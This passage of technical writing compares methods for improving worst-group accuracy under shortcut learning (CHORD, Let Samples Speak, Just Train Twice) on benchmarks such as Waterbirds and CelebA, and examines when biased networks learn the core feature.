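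Li and colleagues tested the check against corrupted splits on CelebA by adding one pretrained representation and replacing its proposed split with a random one. Worst-group accuracy fell from 85.9% to 77.1% without the check, but only to 83.4% with it. They did not test the check with wrong labels.

The next table compares the two methods. Both use the same architectures, use the network from the last epoch, and fit their corrections to the validation data without group labels.

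| Dataset | *Let Samples Speak* | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| CelebA | 84.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| CivilComments | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 70.2% | 71.4% |

CHORD is better on all five datasets. The clearest gain is on CelebA, and that gain remained when Li and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with three seeds.

This table omits Just Train Twice, which reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 69.3% on CivilComments, because the conditions differ too much. Liu and colleagues used group labels for tuning but did not train on the validation set. In Waterbirds, half of the validation photographs are exceptions, compared with 5% of the training photographs, so methods that train on the validation photographs have a considerable advantage. As in the comparison with BAM, the CivilComments figures may also be based on different groups.

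In an experiment that bears more directly on whether a biased network is useful, Li and colleagues replaced the centroid rule with the ordinary network's mistakes, the kind of signal that Just Train Twice uses. Retraining the last layer with equal numbers of correctly and wrongly classified examples gave 44.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. With the rescaling and the check, the same mistakes gave 82.3%, two points less than the centroid rule. An ordinary network's mistakes can therefore be informative enough if the method filters them carefully.

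All of this depends on the ordinary network learning the core feature, which is less likely when exceptions are rarer. *Bias In, Bias Out?* tested this on Corrupted CIFAR-10, using the true shortcut labels.

| Exceptions | Ordinary network | Subnetwork, weights unchanged | Subnetwork, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |
| 1% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| 2% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
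| 5% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |

When exceptions to the shortcut made up at least 2% of the training data, switching off parts of the network was enough to improve it. At 1% or less, this did not help, and accuracy rose only when further training changed the network's weights. That training counted the exceptions more heavily, so without shortcut labels, someone would first have to find them, which is the task biased networks were designed for.
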